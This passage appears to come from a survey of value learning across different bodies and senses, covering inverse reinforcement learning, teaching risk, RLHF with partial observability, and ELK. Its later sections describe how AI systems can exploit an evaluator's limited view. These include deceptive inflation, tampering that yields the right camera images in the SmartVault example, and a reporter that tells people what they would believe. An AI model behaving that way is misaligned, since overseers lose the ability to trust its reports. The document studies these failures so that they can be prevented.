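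IRL is ambiguous even when the bodies are the same. Arora and Doshi credit Russell and Andrew Ng with first noticing that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal for it. Under the noisy-optimal likelihood, the zero reward predicts random behaviour, so non-random behaviour counts against it, but other ambiguities remain.

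### Construals and the bakery

Rane and colleagues study an observer who is wrong about the dynamics a person plans with. People often plan with a *construal*, a simplified picture of the situation that leaves out some of what is there. Someone who hasn't noticed a bike lane may stand in it, and an observer who assumes that everyone sees the lane might conclude that this person wants a bicycle to hit them. Rane and colleagues therefore infer the reward and the construed dynamics T̃ together:

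P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

Their main example is Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

They turned this into mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and three-by-three blocks of blue squares. Dark blue squares stop movement, but light blue squares, called notches, let a person through. Four simulated demonstrators, covering every combination of preferring pink or yellow and understanding or ignoring the notches, each went through three mazes. The hard case was the demonstrator who preferred pink but ignored the notches. Without them, the pink goal was accessible in only one maze, so this demonstrator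 went to pink once and to yellow twice. Standard IRL, which inferred only the reward, gave yellow the higher reward with confidence. The joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the demonstrator understood the notches, the two models did about equally well.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose people choose the goal they prefer nine times out of ten when both seem accessible. If both goals are always accessible, the probability of this record is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 for someone who prefers pink and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for someone who prefers yellow, so yellow looks nine times as likely. But if the demonstrator ignores the notches, both trips to yellow were forced. Only the maze where the demonstrator had a choice is then evidence of preference, and the probabilities are 0.9 for pink and 0.1 for yellow. If all four combinations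 of preference and accessibility were equally likely at the start, the probability that the demonstrator prefers pink is now 0.909/1.09, or about 83%.

Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people and asked whether each demonstrator had realised that the notches were passable and which goal the demonstrator preferred. In the hard case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in each of the other three cases. Participants' judgements correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint model and 0.757 with those of standard IRL, but each correlation rests on only four cases, so the comparison is weak. The instructions told participants that people always choose their preferred goal if they think it is accessible, and that some people might overlook the notches. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this explanation once they know about it, but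 not that they would think of it unprompted.

In the same formula, T̃ could represent the true dynamics of the nurse's body instead of a mistaken belief. The robot would then look for the combination of values and physical abilities that best explains what she does. The study did not test this, since its demonstrators could all make the same moves and differed only in what they noticed. A later paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), does cite the lack of a shared embodiment as a reason to expect more misalignment between people and AI than among people.

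### How much a wrong model can cost

To show how bad the error can be, Rane and colleagues use a bound from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

|V₁ − V₂| ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T(· | s,a) − T′(· | s,a)‖₁

V₁ and V₂ are the true returns of two policies, one learned with matching dynamics and one with mismatched dynamics. |R|max is the largest absolute reward. The last factor is the largest *L1 difference* between the two dynamics over all states and actions. For a given state and action, the L1 difference is the sum of the absolute differences between the two dynamics' probabilities for each next state. It ranges from 0 when the probabilities are identical to 2 when the two dynamics never lead to the same next state.

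With γ = 0.9, |R|max = 1 and an L1 difference of 0.1, the bound is 0.9/0.01 × 0.1 = 9. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An L1 difference of 0.1 means that 5% of the probability moves from one outcome to another, so even this small mismatch could in principle remove nearly all of the return.

Viano and colleagues apply the bound to an expert and a learner that act under different dynamics, as when a self-driving car learns from demonstrations in a car with different technical characteristics. Rane and colleagues apply it to the mismatch between the true dynamics and the demonstrator's construal of them. Both papers call the bound tight, but the example that Viano and colleagues offer as proof has a gap of γ/(1 − γ) times the L1 difference. With the numbers above, that is 0.9, a tenth of what the bound permits. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch,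 but not that it can be as large as the bound.

When a learner's body differs from the expert's, the learner can end up copying the expert's accidents on purpose. In one example, an expert's action leads to a good state 95% of the time and a bad state 5% of the time, while the same action always works for the learner. The standard algorithm makes the learner visit each state as often as the expert did, so the learner deliberately goes to the bad state 5% of the time. Similarly, if a nurse with unsteady hands spilled one cup in twenty, a robot with a steady gripper that learned from her this way would deliberately spill one in twenty too.

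To handle the mismatch in dynamics, Viano and colleagues train the learner against an imaginary opponent that takes over some of its moves. The opponent then accounts for the bad outcomes, so the learner doesn't have to cause them on purpose. If the opponent's strength fits the size of the mismatch, which someone still has to estimate, the gap in the example disappears. In grid-world tests, this method outperformed standard IRL as the expert's dynamics became noisier, though it sometimes did slightly worse when there was little noise.

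The bound is almost useless when the bodies are very different. With rewards between −1 and 1, no two returns can differ by more than 20, and the bound exceeds 20 once the L1 difference passes about 0.22. If a push rolls a patient over when the nurse does it but never moves him when the robot does, the difference for that one action is 2 and the bound is 180. The bound also applies only if both agents have the same states and actions, so someone has to solve the correspondence problem first. If the robot can't reach some of the nurse's states, it can't match how often she visits them.

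### Rewards on outcomes and rewards on actions

Viano and colleagues use rewards that depend only on states, because how good an action is depends on the dynamics. A reward for the nurse's two-armed pull is useless to a robot with one gripper, but the robot can still aim for a reward based on the patient lying on his right side.

Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what a transferable reward would be. A learned reward is *disentangled* from a set of dynamics if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every one of them. The main obstacle is *reward shaping*, in which a bonus for approaching good states is added to the reward without changing what the agent should do. For any function Φ of the state, the shaped reward is

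r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Under the original dynamics, this lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The probabilities in the noisy-optimal policy don't change, so no amount of observation can distinguish r̂ from r.

De Blanc's four-cell corridor from the previous section shows what happens in a new body. The true reward r is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, γ is 0.9, and Φ is the number of the cell. In the demonstrator's body, command *a* moves right and command *b* moves left. A learner that attaches rewards to states and commands could arrive at these values:

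| Command | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *b* | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

In the demonstrator's body, the best policy for these values is to walk to the right end and stay there, as it should be. Suppose the new body's motors are wired in reverse, so that *a* moves left. Command *a* still earns more in every cell, so the agent walks to the left end and pushes against the wall forever, collecting 0.8 per step. With the original reward on cells, it would use *b* and walk to the right end.

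Fu and colleagues therefore let the learned reward depend only on the current state. They also require the dynamics to be *decomposable*, which roughly means that transitions must link the states closely enough to separate the reward from the shaping. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines this requirement in terms of the rank of a matrix.

This restriction excludes values that don't show in the patient's final position, such as the gentleness of a turn or consent to being washed. Designers can get round this by adding more to the state, such as the force on the patient's skin or whether he agreed to the turn. They then have to know in advance which facts about an action matter, and the robot has to be able to sense those facts.

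### What one set of dynamics leaves open

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how much of a reward can be learned from behaviour. It proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how people choose actions, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may be as wrong as possible under another, even if the dynamics are nearly the same. A slightly different discount factor is enough to cause the same problem for any model of behaviour whose predictions are unchanged by reward shaping.

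Demonstrations under different dynamics can help. If the corridor's demonstrator also walked to the right end with the motors reversed, the shaped values in the table would predict the wrong commands and the learner could reject them. Earlier work showed that two experts with the same reward are enough if their dynamics meet a rank condition. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this condition isn't sufficient when the learner sees only a sample of the experts' behaviour rather than their full policies. It replaces the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the dynamics are. Two experts whose dynamics differ enough guarantee transfer to any dynamics, and under a further condition one expert is enough for small changes in dynamics.

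In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the dynamics for the next demonstration. It tries the available options in turn until it has a usable estimate, then picks whichever should be most informative. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The method's guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of noise. If the expert falls short of this, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

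For the care robot, the varied dynamics could come from nurses of different heights and strengths, or from one nurse who sometimes has a hoist. If they all want the same things for their patients, their differences help separate what they value from what they can manage. Villin and colleagues state that behaviour can't reveal the reward of states that nobody can reach, however many demonstrations there are, and that a fixed error may remain for dynamics outside the set the learner can choose from. Because all the nurses have human bodies, none of them can hold a patient's leg in one position for six hours, so a learner can't tell from their behaviour whether the patient would be grateful or in agony.

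### "Cannot" and "does not want to"

One reply is that the robot only needs a proper model of the nurse. If it knows her strength, her reach and what she has noticed, it can allow for them and treat the rest of her behaviour as evidence of her values. The bakery study gives this some support, since its joint model recovered a preference that standard IRL got wrong. Bodies may be easier to model than beliefs, because engineers can measure how much a person can lift without inferring it from behaviour.

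The joint model succeeded because one of the explanations it considered was correct. Rane and colleagues had programmed in the possibility that people overlook notches, and they say such a simple model would clearly be insufficient in real settings, which have countless more features. If the model omits the person's actual limitation, the learner has to explain its effects some other way, probably as a preference.

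Even a correct list of explanations may not be enough, because behaviour depends on the reward and the dynamics only through the policy they produce together. Two combinations that produce the same policy are therefore indistinguishable. A patient who leaves a glass of water untouched may not be thirsty, or may be unable to reach it. A robot could let her go thirsty by always assuming she doesn't want the water, or keep offering her drinks she has refused by always assuming she can't reach it. Watching her for longer in the same position won't show which is true, but moving the glass next to her hand might, because it gives her a choice, as the one open maze did for the demonstrator who preferred pink.

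Measuring the nurse's reach would also help with the glass, but physical measurements would not show why she stops doing something she is able to do. If she can hold a patient's leg for ten minutes but stops after two, her arms may ache or the patient may have winced, and a strength test would not rule out either explanation. If nurses with stronger arms held the same patients' legs for longer, that would be some evidence that aching arms were the reason. No nurse's behaviour can show whether the patient would want a gripper to hold his leg until morning, so someone would have to ask him.

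## When human and machine sense different things

A patient's answer may not help the robot much if it concerns something the robot can't sense. For example, he might say that his leg itches under the cast, but neither a thermal camera nor a force sensor gives a reading that rises with the itch. Conversely, the robot's force sensors may register a load on his hip that a nurse watching on a screen can't see, so she has to judge the robot's conduct without knowing about it.

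### How much of the reward is out of sight

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on the harm that a missing sense can do. Their teacher describes each state s by a list of measurable properties, or *features*, written φ(s). The true reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

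The weight vector w is scaled to length 1. The learner receives only A·φ(s), not φ(s) itself, where A is a matrix that the paper calls the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the others. It can also combine features, as a thermal camera does when a fever and a warm blanket both raise the same reading.

The *teaching risk* is

ρ(A; w) = max w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

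A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in the features that leaves all of the learner's readings unchanged. The teaching risk is the largest gain in true reward from such a change of length 1, and it equals the length of the part of w that A maps to zero. It lies between 0 and 1. If comfort depended on warmth with a weight of 0.6 and on freedom from pain with a weight of 0.8, a robot that sensed only warmth would have a teaching risk of 0.8.

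Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells. At every step the agent moves one cell left or right, and at either end it has to turn back. Each cell is its own feature, and the weights are (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1). Dividing by the vector's length, √2.5 (about 1.58), gives scaled weights of about (−0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32, 0.63), with squares of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The paper discusses a learner that sees only the middle cell. The other rows of this table apply the same definition to other sensors.

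| What the learner senses | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| The middle cell | √(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 1 |
| The middle cell and the right end | √(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.77 |
| The middle cell and both ends | √(0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.45 |
| Every cell except the middle | 0 |
| A single reading equal to w·φ(s) | 0 |

The number of sensors matters less than what they measure. One sensor that measured the valued combination directly could replace four sensors on separate cells. Haug and colleagues point out that installing such a sensor amounts to telling the learner the reward, so they assume that none is available. In a sickroom, a patient who can say how comfortable he is comes fairly close to being such a sensor, as long as he is awake and willing to report discomfort.

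### Why perfect demonstrations are not enough

The learner in this work uses a standard form of IRL that looks for a policy π whose expected discounted feature sums, μ(π), match the teacher's. A policy's true return is w·μ(π), so a learner that matched every sum would do exactly as well as the teacher. But the learner can match only the sums it observes, A·μ(π).

In the five-cell world, the best policy goes to the right end and then alternates between cells 5 and 4. Its mirror image goes to the left end and alternates between cells 1 and 2. If the starting cell is random and the discount factor γ is 0.9, both policies visit the middle cell 0.542 times on average, counting later visits for less. The learner gets only this figure from the demonstrations, and more perfect runs would only confirm it. With the original weights, however, the best policy has a return of 6.20 and its mirror image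 has −6.20.

A teacher who wanted to limit the damage if the learner copied the wrong policy would do better to demonstrate mediocre behaviour than perfect behaviour. Haug and colleagues consider a teacher who goes to the middle cell and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, which by the same calculation gives a return of 2.09. The only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between cells 3 and 2 and has a return of −2.09.

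The paper's first theorem bounds the loss in general. If the learner's visible totals are within ε of the teacher's, then

|w·μ(πᵀ) − w·μ(πᴸ)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w) · diam μ(Π)

Here πᵀ is the teacher's policy and πᴸ is the learner's. The number σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any direction perpendicular to those it maps to zero. The first term accounts for imperfect copying. The last factor, diam μ(Π), is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, so it depends on what the agent can change. If nothing the care robot can do affects the itch, its inability to sense the itch does not make its policy any worse.

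For the learner that sees only the middle cell, the bound is realistic. In scaled weights, the best policy and its mirror image differ by 7.85 in return, while their feature totals are 8.30 apart. With a sensor added at the right end, the risk is 0.77 and the theorem still allows a loss of at least 6.4, but there would actually be no loss. The best policy visits the right end more often than any other policy does, so a learner that matched its total for that cell would have to copy the teacher exactly.

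Proposition 1 of the paper states that if the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal to the learner under every reward the learner can consider. This does not always hold. In the same case, the best policy looks optimal to a learner that sees the right end and takes it to be the rewarding place. The proof assumes that the feature totals of all policies form a region with a smooth boundary, but in a world with finitely many states and actions that region has corners. The teaching risk is best read as a limit on the damage rather than an estimate of it.

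### Choosing the next sensor

Demonstrations alone can't fix a blind spot, so Haug and colleagues also let the teacher extend the learner's worldview. The teacher might install a sensor on a robot or point out a quantity that a human learner had been ignoring. She can only add features from a fixed list, because sensors cost money and people can only learn features they can understand. In each round, the TRGREEDY algorithm adds the feature that lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner then trains again on the teacher's demonstrations.

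Starting from the middle cell, this algorithm would add one end, then the other, then cells 2 and 4, and the risk would fall from 1 to 0.77, 0.45, 0.32 and 0. A sensor at either end would be enough for the learner to copy a perfect demonstration, so the later sensors would be unnecessary here, but they would matter if the demonstrations were less informative.

The experiments used larger grids, divided into square blocks with one feature per block. On a 20 × 20 grid with 100 features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random worldviews of every size from one row to a hundred and had each learner imitate an optimal teacher. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, which supports the theory. But many did well at fairly high risk, and the researchers call their bound overly conservative. Learners with a large blind spot also did better when later rewards counted for nearly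 as much as early ones, because they then had time to reach a distant rewarding block and didn't have to know where the nearest one was.

On a smaller grid with a few valuable blocks and a few harmful obstacles, the algorithm usually chose one of these first, which is sensible. In the main comparison, over 100 random grids with 70 teachable features each, it did significantly better than adding features at random. Simulating the learner's training with each candidate feature and picking the one with the best result did slightly better still, but this was far slower and works only if the teacher knows how the learner learns.

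A nurse could not use the method as it stands. Her idea of comfort would have to be linear in the features, but warmth is pleasant up to a point and then unpleasant, so someone would need to replace temperature with a feature such as "within the right range". She would also need to know A, including which things the thermal camera can't distinguish. Finally, she would need w, but if she could list the weights of everything that makes a patient comfortable, she would already have a specification, and the only remaining problem would be the robot's sensors. Rough estimates of the weights may still be useful. If she thinks freedom from pain has a weight between 0.5 and 0.9, and warmth makes up the rest, then a robot that senses only warmth has a teaching risk between 0.5 and 0.9, even with a better thermal camera.

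### When the person sees less than the machine

People also specify values by judging what a system has done. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, an evaluator compares two recordings of behaviour and picks the one she prefers. The system then fits a reward function to many such choices. The usual model of her choices is

P(ζ preferred to ζ′) = σ((G(ζ) − G(ζ′))/β), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

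where ζ and ζ′ are sequences of states, G is the true return and β is a noise parameter. If the evaluator sees everything, enough comparisons determine G up to an added constant, because each probability reveals the difference between two returns. Skalse and colleagues had proved this earlier. The constant is harmless, since it doesn't affect which policy is best.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. From an observation o, she forms a belief B(ζ | o) about the sequence behind it, and she compares recordings by the return she expects under that belief. If the designers ignore this and run standard RLHF, the system learns a different function:

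G_obs(ζ) = Σ B(ζ′ | o(ζ)) · G(ζ′), summed over all ζ′

This is how good a sequence looks to the evaluator. The equation covers the case in which each sequence always produces the same observation.

Suppose the nurse reviews the night on video. A still blanket may cover a patient who is sleeping comfortably, which is worth 10, or one who is lying in silent pain, which is worth −10. She gives comfort a probability of 0.8, so her expected value for a still blanket is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. On another night the patient is restless and the robot keeps adjusting his pillows. She can see all of that, and it is worth 4. Standard RLHF assigns 6 to both kinds of still night, so it ranks silent pain above the restless night, although silent pain is worth 14 less. The robot's force sensors may well distinguish the two still nights, but the learned reward is the same for both, so the robot earns no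 extra reward by acting on the difference.

Lang and colleagues prove that errors of this kind take two forms, which can occur together. They compare a policy that is optimal for G_obs but not for G with one that is optimal for G but not for G_obs. In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the first policy's results by more, on average, than she overestimates the second's. In *overjustification*, the first policy gives up real value to reduce her underestimates. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither form requires the system to intend to mislead anyone, because both follow from using a score for appearances as a score for results.

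The paper describes an exception that it calls unrealistic. An evaluator who knew the system's exact policy and the true dynamics, and who reasoned perfectly, could work out the policy's expected return without looking at a recording. Her judgements would then be correct on average even with poor observations.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

A more practical remedy is to model the evaluator's beliefs and interpret her choices in light of them. Lang and colleagues ask how much this could achieve if the model of her beliefs were exactly right and the supply of comparisons unlimited. Let B be the matrix of her beliefs, with one row for each observation, and let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward on states into a return on sequences. Their Theorem 5.2 states that a candidate return function G̃ fits all her choices exactly when

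G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c is harmless again. A function in ker B averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might form, so adding it to G never changes her choices. A function is in im Γ if some reward on states could produce it. The functions in both sets form the *ambiguity*, which no amount of this feedback can remove.

In the sickroom example, setting the value of the restless night at 4 settles the constant. The nurse's choices then show that a still blanket is worth 6 to her, so the values a of comfort and b of silent pain must satisfy 0.8a + 0.2b = 6. The true values, a = 10 and b = −10, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 5 and b = 10, which would make the robot prefer a patient in silent pain to a comfortable one. Even with a perfect model of the nurse's beliefs, the robot could learn either pair.

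Another kind of observation can determine a and b. Suppose some recordings contain a groan. People in pain groan more often than comfortable people, so a groan lowers the nurse's probability of comfort to 0.3. Her choices now also show that 0.3a + 0.7b = −4, and the two equations have only one solution, a = 10 and b = −10, which can be found without her ever learning what happened on any particular night.

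The restriction to im Γ can help in another way. If the reward depends only on the state, an hour of pain has the same value whether or not anyone sees it, so comparisons of afternoons, when the nurse is in the room, would also give the value of pain at night. This works only if the state contains everything that matters. If pain is worse at night because nobody comes, time of day or loneliness has to be part of the state, and comparisons of afternoons are less informative about pain at night.

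In practice, the model of the nurse's beliefs will be somewhat wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B causes only a proportionate error in the inferred returns. That error is larger when the evaluator's beliefs differ less from one observation to the next. In the example, if the robot assumes that the nurse assigns comfort a probability of 0.78 after seeing a still blanket, when she actually assigns 0.8, it infers a = 10.6 and b = −10.3, which is nearly right. But if a groan lowered her probability only from 0.8 to 0.75, the same mistake would lead the robot to infer a = 13.3 and b = −20, doubling the estimated badness of pain.

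Lang and colleagues tested the idea on two small simulated tasks in which an agent installs software and a simulated evaluator reads the log. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four settings. The version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck because, in theory, some ambiguity remained there. In the failed case, two ways of completing the installation left the same log, so the evaluator's comparisons could determine only an average of their values. These results show that the correction can work when the learner is given an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs. They provide little evidence about real evaluators, whose beliefs differ from person to person and who don't form a belief about the entire state of a complicated system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about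 the features that matter to them.

### A formal model of the human's ontology

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this suggestion. They represent a person's ontology as a map from a sequence of events to a list of feature strengths. For a sequence ζ, let f(ζ) be the strengths that are really present, such as how much pain and how much warmth there was over the night. Let b(ζ) be the strengths that the evaluator believes were present after she has observed what she can. If R is the vector of weights she places on the features, then

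true return = f(ζ)·R, and return according to her = b(ζ)·R

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that her values are linear in the features, and that her feedback depends on the features as she believes them to be, with the same weights that apply to the real ones. This means she can be wrong about the facts but not about what she wants. Whoever interprets her feedback also needs a model of both f and b.

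Suppose the feedback determines b(ζ)·R for every sequence ζ. Different weights can fit these values equally well, and the ambiguity is whatever difference in true returns remains among them. Lang and Forré's completeness theorem concerns when this ambiguity vanishes. In the plain linear case, it vanishes if every real feature vector f(ζ) is a weighted sum of believed feature vectors, because the true return of ζ is then the same weighted sum of values that the feedback has already determined. If some f(ζ) is not such a sum, there are weights that fit all the feedback but give different true returns for ζ.

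One of their examples is computer code with a vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't detect. With two features, "runs" and "is vulnerable", the real vector is (1, 1) and the believed one is (1, 0). She praises the code, and her praise taken at face value would count in favour of vulnerable programs. But if she has found a similar flaw in other code, her feedback there reflects a belief of (1, 1) and shows what she thinks of the vulnerability. A learner that correctly models her as having missed the flaw can apply that judgement to the code she praised. If no evaluator ever detected such flaws, the second entry of b(ζ) would always be 0, and feedback would provide no information about that feature's weight.

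Lang and Forré also consider a hand and a button that the evaluator sees only from below. From there, she can judge their alignment more easily than the difference in their height, so a hand that touches the button may look much like one that hovers over it. A learner can still infer what she values despite her mistakes about single recordings, as long as her beliefs about the height vary enough across all the recordings. Lang and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment in which people made this kind of mistake, misreading the movements of a simulated robot hand.

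The teaching risk concerns what the learner can't observe, because Haug and colleagues' matrix A removes features before they reach it. This approach instead concerns what the teacher, the person whose values are in question, can't observe accurately. The map b distorts features before they reach that person, and the learner may be the only party with accurate information about what happened.

Nobody has an exact list of the features in a nurse's head, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A model *covers* the human's model if some choice of weights lets it reproduce both her true returns and her believed returns. A linear translation between the ontologies is enough. If the machine uses features f̂ and b̂, and a matrix Φ satisfies f = Φf̂ and b = Φb̂, then the weights R̂ = ΦᵀR give the same returns as R, because Φf̂·R = f̂·ΦᵀR. The learner can work entirely in its own features, without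 finding Φ or R, as long as the human's features are linear combinations of them.

A richer list of features is more likely to cover the human's concepts, but it makes the remaining ambiguity about the weights worse. Suppose the nurse has one feature, "pain", with a weight of −10, and the robot has separate features for hip pain and heel pain, with correct weights of (−10, −10). If every recording that suggests pain leaves her thinking the hip and the heel are equally likely, her believed features are (0.5, 0.5) each time, and weights of (−20, 0) explain her feedback just as well. The robot might then protect the hip and ignore the heel. A designer therefore needs an ontology large enough to contain the human's concepts and feedback varied enough to determine all the weights.

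Lang and Forré propose building such models from *foundation models*, which are large AI models trained on very broad data. The internal representations of a foundation model might supply features from which the human features can be computed linearly, as well as an estimate of what a person would believe after seeing a given recording. Whether this works depends on how trained systems represent the world, which is an empirical question.

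### The SmartVault

Another way to deal with the evaluator's limited view, besides modelling her beliefs, is to let her ask the machine. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this through a thought experiment. In it, a building called the SmartVault contains a diamond, many sensors, and many actuators that an AI system operates to stop thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow most of what the actuators do.

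The system has a *predictor*, which takes the camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video scores best. The owner cares about the diamond, but this procedure defines her goal in terms of images. The system can satisfy such a goal just by producing the right images, as with the care robot that only had to see a warm, even thermal image. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the system maximises G_obs.

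Adding more cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible but don't want to depend on it, because adding cameras might stop helping when the system's plans are sufficiently sophisticated. They also consider it unstable for people to have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. In the five-cell world, a new sensor permanently removes a blind spot because A stays the same whatever the learner does, but in the SmartVault, the system's actions can change how the images relate to the room.

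"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes using what the predictor has already worked out. To predict correctly what a camera will show after someone has interfered with it, the predictor must in some way represent the interference. A second component, the *reporter*, could be trained to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The owner could then specify what should be true in the room, not only what the camera should show. The report suggests that honest answers to a narrow range of questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI.

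The predictor and the owner may have different world models. The report makes this precise by supposing that both use a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The owner's net may have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. Translation is simple here, since a program can search the points for the diamond and check which of the owner's descriptions fits, but for other concepts nobody may know how to translate.

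Designers would therefore have to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training might produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the owner's and answers with what she ought to believe. The *human simulator* works out what she would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The two give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they do equally well on the training examples. They disagree only where people would be wrong, and nobody can supply reliable answers for those cases. If some training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits the training examples better than the direct translator does.

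This resembles the mirror-image corridor, where one bell at the right end was enough to decide between the two translations. An equivalent for the SmartVault would be a case that misleads people at first but whose true answer they later learn for certain. Such cases exist, but a reporter could learn to imitate a person who has seen the later evidence, and it would still go wrong where no later evidence comes.

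No real predictor is a tidy Bayes net, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, but they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so one coherent case in which a method fails counts against it. They also doubt that a messier system would be easier to get honest answers from. The thought experiment shows that good performance on the training examples doesn't guarantee the right translation, but it doesn't estimate how often training would produce the wrong one. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement that followed the report, said that the problem was unsolved in the worst case and that such situations might or might not come up in practice.

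The diamond is also an easy case because everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be in a room, and the predictor needs to keep track of it to predict the images. A care robot that predicts its own thermal images has less need to represent an itch. If an itch never changes the heat or force that its sensors register, the robot can predict every reading perfectly without any variable that a reporter could use to determine whether the person has an itch. The nurse can't see the itch either, but can imagine having one.

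## Experiments that transfer rewards and preferences between bodies

The care robot is imaginary, but robotics researchers have run many experiments in which one body learns from another. Most involve simple tasks, such as sweeping blocks into a corner, where anyone can see whether the robot succeeded. Some transfer a reward or a set of preferences, and others transfer the policy.

### A reward learned from videos

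*XIRL* (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning; Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) tries to teach robots a task from videos of other bodies doing it. Videos don't record motor commands, and different bodies may need different strategies. To put five pens in a cup, a person would probably scoop them all up at once, while a two-fingered gripper might have to move them one by one. The two videos would have few movements in common, but both would show an empty cup being filled. XIRL tries to learn this shared progress toward completing the task.

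It trains an *encoder* φ, a neural network that turns each video frame into a list of 32 numbers, the frame's *embedding*. The training method, temporal cycle-consistency, takes frame t from one video, finds the frame in a second video with the closest embedding, and then finds that frame's closest match in the first video. (In practice, both steps use an average of the frames, weighted by closeness.) If the final match is frame μ, the error is (μ − t)², so starting at frame 12 and ending at frame 15 gives an error of 9. Reducing this error over many pairs of videos gives frames from the same stage of the task similar embeddings, whichever body they show, without anyone having to label the frames or the bodies.

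The reward is the closeness of the current scene to the finished task:

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

Here φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos, and κ is a scaling constant. The formula contains no motor commands, so an agent with a new body can use it to learn its own way to the goal by trial and error. This follows the advice of Fu and colleagues to attach rewards to states.

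In principle, cycle-consistency has the same ambiguity as the mirror-image corridor. The encoder could recognise the gripper in an image and give the gripper's frames the embeddings of the other bodies' frames in reverse order. Nearly every round trip would still end where it began, but finished scenes would match unfinished ones. The reason this doesn't happen is presumably that an unswept floor looks much the same whichever body is on it. The encoder starts from general image features, and would have to unlearn that resemblance to reverse the order.

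Zakka and colleagues tested the method in a two-dimensional simulation where an agent has to push three pieces of debris into a pink zone. The agent had one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick could sweep up all the debris at once. The gripper often had to fetch one piece at a time, and its demonstrations took 2.3 times as long on average. The researchers trained the encoder on successful demonstrations by three of the bodies and used the resulting reward to train the fourth, then repeated this with each body in turn. The new bodies learned the task faster with this reward than with the other learned rewards tested, and in some cases faster than with the true reward, which increases only when debris is in the zone, not as it gets closer.

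A simulated robot arm also learned to push an object using a reward derived from videos of real people. It needed fewer attempts than with an earlier method that required frames to be matched by hand. In a recording from another task, an arm collides with a drawer instead of opening it. The true reward stays at zero, but the learned reward gives the arm partial credit for having moved towards the drawer. Zakka and colleagues present this as an advantage, because partial credit helps an agent learn. Rewarding a movement that ends in a collision would be less desirable if the arm were reaching for a patient.

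### When some demonstrations are bad

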